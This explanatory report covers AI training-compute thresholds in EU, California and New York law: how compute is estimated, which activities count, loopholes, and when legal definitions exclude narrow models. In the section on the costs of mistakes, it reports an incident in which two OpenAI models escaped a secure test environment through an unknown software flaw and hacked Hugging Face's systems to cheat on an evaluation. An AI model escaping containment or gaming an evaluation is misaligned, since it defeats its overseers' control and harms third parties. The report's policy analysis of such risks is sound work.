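# Judging whether an AI model above a training-compute threshold is a low-risk exception

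## What compute thresholds are for and which models they may catch by mistake

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which the law places extra duties on an AI model's developer. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted at least one. Legislators use them to identify the few models that might contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack, before anyone knows in detail what those models can do. Computation is only a rough sign of danger, so a threshold can also catch models that pose very little danger.

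### Training compute and why regulators count it

During training, a developer feeds a model examples and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that legislators write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. A processor performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such processors running continuously at full speed would need a little under twelve days.

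The case for counting FLOP rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance rises predictably as computation, data and parameters increase. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call the resulting rule "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives a similar account in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it reads the EU's AI Act. It says that training compute typically rises in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure reflects both, and that providers (the companies or bodies that develop models and put them on the market) can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

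Besides being simple, a compute threshold can be applied before a model is trained. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, but developers reserve processors long before a large training run begins, so they know roughly how much computation it will use. A regulator can therefore learn that a powerful model is coming while its developer still has time to prepare for the risks. California's legislature had this advantage in mind when it passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute meets the first two criteria well but is harder for outsiders to verify,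 because usually only the developer has a full record of the training run.

### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

Two of the lines in the table are European and two American. New York's has not yet taken effect.

| Threshold | Models covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, above 10^23 FLOP | Models that generate text or speech, or make images or video from text | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
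| EU, above 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose AI models | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft | Same dates |
| California, above 10^26 operations | Foundation models | Publish a transparency report at release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force |
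| New York, above 10^26 operations | Foundation models | Much as in California, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The EU dates come from *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, last updated in October 2026. The New York entry reflects the March 2026 amendments, which brought the state's RAISE Act close to California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT.

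The Commission chose the 10^23 figure as an indication that a model is general-purpose, because training a model with about a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes that much compute. The figure does not appear in the AI Act, and the duties that come with it concern paperwork and copyright. Duties related to catastrophic harm begin at 10^25 in Europe and at 10^26 in the two American states, and most arguments about low-risk exceptions are about those two thresholds.

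### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Legislators care about dangerous capability, but they measure computation instead. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches a model that does not pose the risk it targets, and under-inclusive when it misses one that does.

Pistillo and Villalobos studied ways of raising a model's capabilities without the training compute this would normally require. One is model reuse, in which a developer trains a new model with the help of an existing one. They suggest that regulators assume reuse can cut the training compute needed by up to about ten times, so a model trained this way with a little over 10^24 FLOP might match one trained from scratch at the European threshold. A developer can also let a finished model use far more compute on each answer. They estimate that using a hundred or a thousand times the efficient amount usually reduces the training compute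 needed by about a factor of a hundred. A threshold on training compute alone can miss both kinds of model.

A higher threshold catches fewer low-risk models by mistake but can miss more risky ones. California's legislators set theirs ten times higher than the EU's and reserved the heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, with the stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that models from these smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, and a provider that thinks the law has caught its model by mistake can argue for an exemption.

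*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary". It advises policymakers to state clearly what outcome they want before choosing a number, and to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. Without a stated purpose, policymakers cannot tell whether a threshold has caught a given model by mistake.

### Narrow, weak or contained

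People who argue that a model is a low-risk exception often run three separate claims together.

A narrow model can do only a small set of tasks well, whatever its size. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. The model generates text and exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but the Commission does not regard it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

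A model can also be weak for its compute. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a general chatbot, but with badly filtered data and outdated methods. The chatbot might handle as broad a range of tasks as its rivals' models but perform only as well as the ones they had two years earlier.

Other models are contained. For example, a laboratory might train a model as capable as any in the world and let only its own researchers use it, or sell access to it behind filters that block dangerous requests. The model's capabilities are broad and strong, so the claim of low risk depends on who can reach them.

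Claims that a model is narrow, weak or contained each need separate evidence. To show that a model is narrow, a provider has to test it on tasks outside its specialty. Showing that it is weak requires comparing its scores with those of the best current models. A claim of containment depends on access and security, which can change suddenly if the company alters its plans or somebody steals the weights (the file of trained parameters). Establishing one claim does not establish the others. For example, a model that only designs proteins is narrow, but it might still help someone make a toxin.

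### What EU law means by systemic risk

The AI Act's extra duties are aimed at "systemic risk", which must meet three conditions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that build on the model.

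Disputes over exceptions are mostly about the first condition. Under this definition, a harm that a far less advanced model could cause just as easily is not a systemic risk, however unpleasant it is. The meaning of "most advanced" also changes over time, because when a provider contests its model's status, the Commission compares the model with the best ones at the time of notification. Test scores that would have defeated a provider's claim that its model is weak could therefore support the same claim two years later.

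A list of concrete dangers makes the definition usable. It appears in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Providers who sign it must always assess four "specified" risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, or by making the weapons' effects much worse.
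- Loss of control: people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for instance through automated discovery of software flaws.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

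For weapons and cyberattacks, a provider has to consider whether its model *significantly* lowers the barriers for an attacker or significantly increases the damage, so a model that only repeats textbook content would matter little. Signatories must also look beyond the four risks for other risks to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Code's examples include major accidents, sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. The last two are relevant to models that produce only pictures.

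California and New York instead use the term "catastrophic risk" and define it more narrowly, as a single incident in which the model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Only the European list includes mass political persuasion, so a model with no other plausible danger might be a low-risk exception under the two states' laws but not under the EU's.

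### The four questions

A decision about a particular model involves four questions. They follow the EU's rules, which offer the most ways to be exempted, with the American rules noted where they differ.

1. Is the count above the line? The EU total includes fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data as well as the main training run, and providers should estimate it before that run starts. If the total stays below 10^25 FLOP the presumption does not arise, although the Commission may still designate the model.

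2. Does the legal definition cover the model? In the EU it must be a general-purpose AI model, able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. In California it must be a foundation model, which means that the developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it for general output and made something adaptable to many tasks. A claim that the model is narrow belongs here.

3. Has the provider placed it on the market? Offering the model in the EU through an online interface, a download or an app counts, and so does some use inside the company. Claims of containment by non-release belong here. The question carries less weight in California, where a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a large enough model, and where the biggest developers must report on the risks of using their models internally.

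4. Can the provider rebut the presumption? A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. This is the place for a claim that the model is weak for its compute. Filters and other safeguards do not help, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a systemic risk and not as proof that there is none. American developers have no equivalent: a foundation model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model however badly it performs.

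The assessment of the speech-transcription model ends at the second question, even if its training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The assessment of the disappointing chatbot continues to the fourth question once the chatbot is on sale in Europe. The assessment of the laboratory's in-house model may end at the third question, but it resumes as soon as the laboratory starts to sell the model.

### What each kind of mistake costs

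Wrongly placing a model in the EU's top tier burdens its provider mainly by taking up staff and time. A provider that follows the Code has to write a safety framework, run a full assessment of systemic risks before release, and normally bring in outside evaluators. The Code's drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most of the individual evaluations. An open-source developer also loses exemptions from documentation duties. All these duties apply even while the Commission considers a provider's arguments against the classification. If the provider ignores its duties, the Commission can now restrict the model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The burden is somewhat lighter for a model that really is harmless, since the Code ties the depth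 of scrutiny to the level of risk and waives outside evaluation for models shown to be as safe as one that has already passed.

The opposite mistake, exempting a model that is not low-risk, puts the public at risk. Nobody then has a legal duty to test the model for the four risks before release, guard its weights or tell the authorities when something goes wrong, so the first sign of trouble may be the harm itself. An incident in July 2026 illustrates the capabilities at stake. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Calling those models low-risk because they were confined to a test environment would have been wrong.

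Wrongly including a harmless model is less serious than missing a dangerous one. A provider can recover from wasted compliance work, and the Commission can later release the model from the duties, whereas some of the harms on the Code's list are permanent. That is a reason to put the burden of proof on the provider, as EU law does. But over-inclusion also takes up the regulator's time. Stan put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36 in July 2026. These officials must weigh the evidence for every contested classification, and the provider has the right to see a draft and respond before any rejection. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, and in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety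 unit to 100 people. If the unit stays near its present size while the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows, reviewing harmless models will leave its staff less time for dangerous ones.

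## How to count a model's training compute

Assessing a claim that the law has caught a model by mistake starts with estimating the model's training compute. In the annex to its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission explains how to estimate the operations in any stretch of training and which stretches to include in the total. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative training compute, which also includes other work that makes the model more capable, such as generating training data.

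### Two formulas

A provider can work from its machines or from the model's design. The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of processors, usually GPUs, and L is the time they run, in seconds. H is one chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the developer achieves. The Commission applies the formula to an image generator that took 200,000 GPU-hours to train. Assuming a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, it gets about 10^23 FLOP.

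Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to pin down. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it between 20% and 60% for language models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for most training and less for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that phase generating text, which uses the chips less fully. A provider that applies one high figure to the whole project will therefore overcount. Peak speed also varies, because chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer bits. Denain and Wu used 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H800 chip at 16 bits and 1,513 trillion at 8 bits, so using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would undercount the operations by about a third.

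The architecture formula needs no hardware records:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. The factor of six comes from adding the operations in the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change each parameter, which takes about four.

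Two mistakes with this formula can cause very large errors. The first is counting every parameter in a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting only those. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), so entering the total would inflate the result more than thirtyfold. The second mistake is counting each token once when the model sees it many times. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 passes, so D is about 10 trillion.

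### Margins, deadlines and precision

The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported estimate, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. The margin allows for honest error, but the guidelines do not let a provider subtract it from the total. With an error of 30% in either direction, a model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could actually be on the other side of the threshold.

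Erben and colleagues compared the two formulas on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that providers report both results and use the geometric mean (the square root of the two results multiplied together), which would stop a provider from picking whichever method gives the lower number. The simple architecture formula is fairly accurate on its own for some large models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below a detailed calculation.

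Providers estimate a model's training compute before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the total to two significant figures and the method they used to calculate it. If it does not, they must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, because the Commission treats a provider's later training of a model as work on the same model. For example, a chatbot released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could exceed the threshold after a few updates.

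All operations count equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues support this rule because, at the same FLOP count, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. The rule is harder to apply to some experimental models that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. For these, Erben and colleagues advise counting the operations the hardware actually performs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised the EU to write "operations" into the law instead of "floating-point operations". California's SB 53 avoids the problem by counting integer operations as well.

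### What belongs in the total

Under the Commission's general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission's examples are not exhaustive, and it expects the list of exclusions to change as the technology does.

| Activity | Does it count towards 10^25? | The Commission's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Any training that updates the parameters, including fine-tuning | Yes | Contributes directly to the model |
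| Generating private synthetic data (training material made by AI) | Yes, including discarded samples | The provider needed the whole batch to find the good samples |
| Training the weights that a provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | The finished model contains them |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Can be impossible to tell from other public data |
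| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for flaws) | No | Diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one's outputs | No | None given |
| Training helper models, such as reward models that score answers | No | None given |
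| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None given |

Training a parent model does not count, but running it to write private training data does. Running a reward model probably counts too, since the Commission excludes only the compute used to train it. The compute used to generate samples counts even if the provider rejects them from a batch, but an entire synthetic-data experiment that fails does not count. A provider should therefore keep records that show why it abandoned a batch.

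Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also counts, because it changes the parameters. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. Erben and colleagues disagree, because safety training often makes a model more capable too. The compute involved is usually small. Erben and colleagues estimate that training the 405-billion-parameter model Tülu on human preferences with one method took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total training compute.

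The exclusions also affect the choice of formula. Hardware records capture everything that ran on the chips and cannot separate jobs that shared a chip. To leave out evaluations or failed experiments, a provider has to run them on separate machines or calculate the compute for each training phase with the architecture formula.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

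The company then has the model write 25 trillion tokens of practice material, which it keeps private. Writing requires only forward passes, at about 2 × P operations per token, so this adds 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The company selects the best tenth, 2.5 trillion tokens, and trains the model on them, which adds another 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.085 × 10^25 FLOP, which the company would report as 1.1 × 10^25, and it must notify the Commission.

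Treating the synthetic data differently would change the result. The figures below are in units of 10^24 FLOP and exclude the small amount of compute used to choose the best samples.

| Treatment of the generated data | First training run | Generating data | Training on the best tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, all samples counted (the EU rule) | 6.3 | 3.5 | 1.05 | 10.85 |
| Private, discarded samples left out | 6.3 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 7.7 |
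| Made public | 6.3 | 0 | 1.05 | 7.35 |

All three rows describe the same model. The discarded samples account for 29% of the total under the EU rule, and without them the total would not exceed the threshold.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Until recently, training after the main run used too little compute to matter for a threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B on example answers used about 1% as much compute as the main run. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, they estimate that about 20% of the compute was spent after the main run.

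By 2026, extra training could use more compute than the base model's main training run. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on the published weights of Kimi K2.5. Extra training and reinforcement learning used 85% of the total compute, The Decoder reported in *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. At that ratio, a model whose base took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train would take 2 × 10^25 in total. A provider that counts only the main run could therefore underestimate the total by a factor of more than six. The company doing the extra training may also become responsible for the modified model, since the Commission generally treats it as the provider once its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

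The Commission does not give a separate method for reinforcement learning, but its general rule covers both the attempts and the updates. Counting only the updates could miss nearly all the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, less than a five-hundredth as much.

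Researchers disagree about how much capability reinforcement learning compute adds. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that the method is extremely inefficient. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on scaling up reinforcement learning are thin and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit it with major recent gains. The Decoder reported that Composer 2.5 matched leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on coding tests, which fits their view, at least for programming. A provider would therefore need test results to show that a model is weak, even if reinforcement learning makes up most of its compute total.

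### Compute that adds little capability

A model can exceed the threshold with compute that did little to improve it. Its developer may have discarded most of the data it generated, trained repeatedly on the same material, used inefficient methods or combined weights that overlap. Not counting such compute would put fewer low-risk models above the threshold, but most of the possible exclusions would also let capable models fall below it.

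The compute used to generate discarded data is the most tempting to leave out. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any reusable synthetic data, kept or discarded, and count only the compute used to train on it. They argue that such data resembles a purchased data set because a company can store it, sell it or use it to train other models. Auditors can rarely tell which model wrote it. Companies also vary in how much they reject, so one laboratory might use ten times more compute than another to produce the same final sample. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

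The argument for counting rejected samples is that generating many answers and keeping only the best uses compute to improve the data. If the company in the worked example had generated 250 trillion tokens and kept the best hundredth, it would have spent 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP on generation alone. Under a rule that ignored discarded samples, the count would still be 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule that excluded only samples discarded for mechanical reasons, such as being duplicates or breaking off halfway, would be much harder to exploit.

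Excluding repeated passes over the same data from the compute count could exempt the kind of training that now produces some of the strongest coding models, because developers often run reinforcement learning on the same tasks many times. The argument for excluding them is that repetition gives the model less new material for the same compute. Training a 70-billion-parameter model ten times over on 1.5 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training it once on 15 trillion, but uses only a tenth as much distinct data.

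Inefficient methods are even harder to account for in a formula. Erben and colleagues cite research in which better training data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, with about 2% more compute. To discount FLOP for a developer with poor data or outdated methods, a regulator would have to decide how much an efficient developer would have needed. By the same logic, it would have to add FLOP for unusually efficient developers. Test scores in the provider's rebuttal show more directly how capable a model is, including when an older model above the threshold has fallen behind the frontier.

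The safest correction is to avoid double-counting the training that merged models share. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised copies with another 1.5 × 10^24 each, and merges them. Counting the base once gives 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting it twice gives 1.56 × 10^25. The company trained the base only once, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting it once, though the guidelines do not address this case. The choice is less clear for unrelated models. If a company combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, because the combination is unlikely to be ten times as capable. They concede that developers could hide compute this way. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that go into the model.

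### The loopholes that remain

Ignoring reused weights altogether would leave a much bigger gap. A developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start the count from zero. Casper and colleagues would generally leave out the compute behind free, open resources, partly because records of it are poor. But to stop developers resetting the count this way, they suggest that regulators still count the compute behind anything the developer itself released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began. The EU already counts reused weights, but it has no such safeguard for synthetic data, so the company in the worked example could escape the presumption by putting its 25 trillion tokens online.

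Pistillo and Villalobos argue more generally that developers have an incentive to shift their effort to any technique that raises capability without adding to the count. They wrote about the EU's law and a since-revoked American executive order that left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have improved a model below the threshold by heavy fine-tuning instead of training a larger one. They found that fine-tuning raised performance by about 2% once it used 14.4% as much compute as the original run. They proposed counting fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whereas the EU counts all of it.

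A second technique, model expansion, starts from a small trained model and enlarges it. The estimated saving is between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the large model from scratch. Under the EU's rule on reused weights, the compute spent on the small model counts toward the total, but the total still looks low for what the finished model can do.

Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a developer trains a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and has it generate 2 trillion private tokens. The developer then trains a new 70-billion-parameter model on those tokens and 10 trillion public ones. Generating the private tokens takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and training the new model takes about 5 × 10^24, for a total of 6.6 × 10^24. That total excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model. If reuse saves as much compute as Pistillo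 and Villalobos estimate, the smaller model might match one trained from scratch with compute well above the threshold. Casper and colleagues praised an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines for counting parent models' training compute, but the final version leaves it out.

There are practical reasons for the change. Erben and colleagues describe a public data set that drew on 17 models, many of them closed systems whose training compute nobody outside the companies knows. It is also impossible to say what share of a parent model's training a new model has inherited. Pistillo and Villalobos's tenfold correction for reused models avoids those questions, but applying it in full to every such model would put many ordinary ones over the threshold.

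A count of training compute leaves out the extra compute a model uses to produce answers, which can reduce the training compute it needs, most of all in mathematics and coding. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in those fields, using 100,000 to a million times the efficient amount of compute on answers can cut the training compute needed by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU law, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging rules and found that none of them attaches any duty to this kind of compute.

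The exclusion of failed experiments leaves out the most money. Final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Casper and colleagues warn that leaving out abandoned work lets developers omit much of a project. But a laboratory's experiments inform many models, and counting all of them toward one model would push weak models over the threshold along with strong ones. A developer also needs a training run that does count to turn what it learned into a finished model.

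Casper and colleagues propose that developers report the purpose and compute of each activity and justify every estimate and exemption. The EU requires much less, although a provider must document its assumptions. If a provider is below the threshold only because it excluded some compute, such a report would be the best evidence that it has counted correctly.

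## Checking whether the legal definition covers the model

A model above a compute threshold is covered only if it also meets the law's definition. The EU's duties apply only to general-purpose AI models, and California's and New York's apply only to foundation models. These definitions exclude most narrow systems before anyone assesses their risks.

### The EU definition

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must also be able to build it into a variety of systems or applications. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU kept this wording when it amended the Act in July 2026.

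The definition sets no compute figure. It depends on the model's abilities and applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A company that offers a broad language model only inside a customer-service app therefore still has a general-purpose model. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues mention in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that cryptographic checks might tie a broad model to one application or device. They do not settle whether that would take the model outside the definition.

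The Act does not define how much generality is "significant" or how many tasks make a "wide range". Two of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, help a little. Under one, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision, a method in which the model learns by predicting parts of that data. The other gives large generative models as the typical example. The Commission's guidelines also leave "significant generality" undefined, so companies have to examine their models' capabilities closely for themselves, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

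### The Commission's criterion and its exception

Under the indicative criterion in the European Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or make images or video from text. Language includes computer code and speech. The Commission uses this criterion because it decided that it could not list every ability that makes a model general. It gives language a central place because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It included image and video generators because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

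The Commission's consultation draft set the figure at 10^22. The Commission raised it because the smaller models in its original examples were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act is meant to cover. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, the draft also treated the criterion as a rebuttable presumption. The final text calls it only "indicative", and the Commission's Q&A page describes it as "not an absolute rule". In a dispute, the Commission would therefore probably need evidence of what the model can do as well as its FLOP count. The presumption at 10^25 is stronger because it is in the Act itself and the provider has to produce the evidence against it.

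The Commission allows exceptions to the criterion. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model that has both qualities is general-purpose even if it does not meet the criterion.

### The Commission's examples

The guidelines give nine examples of models that fall outside the definition. One is a weak text model trained with 10^22 FLOP. The other eight were trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the figure in the criterion.

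| What the developer trained the model to do | Does it meet the criterion? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes | It generates text |
| Read text aloud | Yes | It generates speech |
| Make music from text prompts that include lyrics | Yes | Sung lyrics count as speech |
| Make sound effects | Yes | It can generate speech, though badly |
| Increase the resolution of images | Yes | It generates images |
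| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes | It generates images |
| Play chess or video games | No | It generates none of the listed outputs |
| Model weather or physical systems | No | It generates none of the listed outputs |

The chess and weather models do not meet the criterion, so their providers do not need the exception. The other six models meet it. Two of these are image-repair models, which do not clearly match the criterion's wording, because it mentions making images from text and they start from an existing image. The Commission says they meet the criterion but excludes them because they are narrow. A provider of an unusual image model should therefore not rely on the criterion's literal wording.

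Because the definition requires a model to perform tasks "competently", a weak second ability does not make a model general. The sound-effects model can produce speech, but the content does not stay consistent even over a short conversation, so the Commission does not treat speech as something the model does well.

All eight exclusions depend on the model being narrow. The transcription model, for example, is outside the definition if transcription is all it can competently do. The examples show that a narrow model can fall outside the definition above 10^23 FLOP, but a provider still has to show that its own model is narrow. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

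### The same models at 10^25 FLOP

All eight models are at 10^24 FLOP, above the 10^23 figure and below the systemic-risk threshold, so the Commission did not have to say what would happen to them at 10^25. Article 51 presumes that a *general-purpose* AI model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but it does not presume that every model above that threshold is general-purpose. A chess engine that can only play chess is therefore still outside the definition if it was trained with 10^25 FLOP, and so is a weather model trained with the same amount of compute.

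The legal test is the same at either size, but for some kinds of model the claim of narrowness is harder to believe at the larger one. Suppose a speech-transcription model has 10 billion parameters and converts each second of sound into 25 tokens. By the architecture formula, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 170 trillion tokens, or nearly two billion hours of audio. Even training on every recording ten times would require almost 200 million hours of recordings. More likely, the company started with a large general language model and trained it further on speech. The base model's compute counts toward the total, and many of its general abilities may have survived the extra training. The claim is easier to believe for a chess engine, because it can produce unlimited training material by playing against itself.

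A provider may have to judge whether the definition covers its model before it can test the model, because the deadline for notifying the Commission can fall before training starts. At that stage, it can judge only from its plans: the training data, the kinds of input and output, and whether users will be able to give the model open-ended instructions. It should check that judgement when the model is finished, and again after any further training.

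The definition can also exclude a dangerous model, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models as having systemic risk. If a company trained a model solely to design toxins, the systemic-risk duties would not apply, however good the model was at its task.

### Leaving by definition and leaving by rebuttal

The duty to notify applies only to providers of general-purpose models. A provider that judges its model to be narrow therefore doesn't notify the Commission, which may never learn that the model exists. A provider that accepts its model is general-purpose but argues that it poses no systemic risk must make its case to the Commission and wait for a reasoned decision.

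| | Provider judges that the model is not general-purpose | Provider rebuts the presumption of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The provider | The Commission |
| What the provider files | Nothing | A notification with its compute estimate, arguments and evidence |
| Duties in the meantime | None | All the systemic-risk duties |
| Duties after success | None | The ordinary duties for general-purpose models |
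| If the model changes | The provider has to notice and reconsider | The provider must notify the Commission again if the change is substantial |
| If the provider is wrong | The Commission can designate the model and fine the provider for not notifying | The Commission rejects the arguments and the duties continue |

Arguing that a model is not general-purpose takes a provider less effort than arguing that it is a low-risk exception. If the argument holds, the provider is also free of the duties on documentation, copyright and training-data summaries, which still apply to a low-risk exception. However, the provider has no official decision to rely on, because the guidelines describe how to contest a classification or a designation but contain no procedure for confirming that a model is not general-purpose.

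A mistake can be expensive because the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition. If the Commission later finds that the provider should have notified it, the provider may already have broken those duties for months or years. The risk of a fine may also last a long time. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft procedural rules for the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces this part of the Act. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to a limit of ten years.

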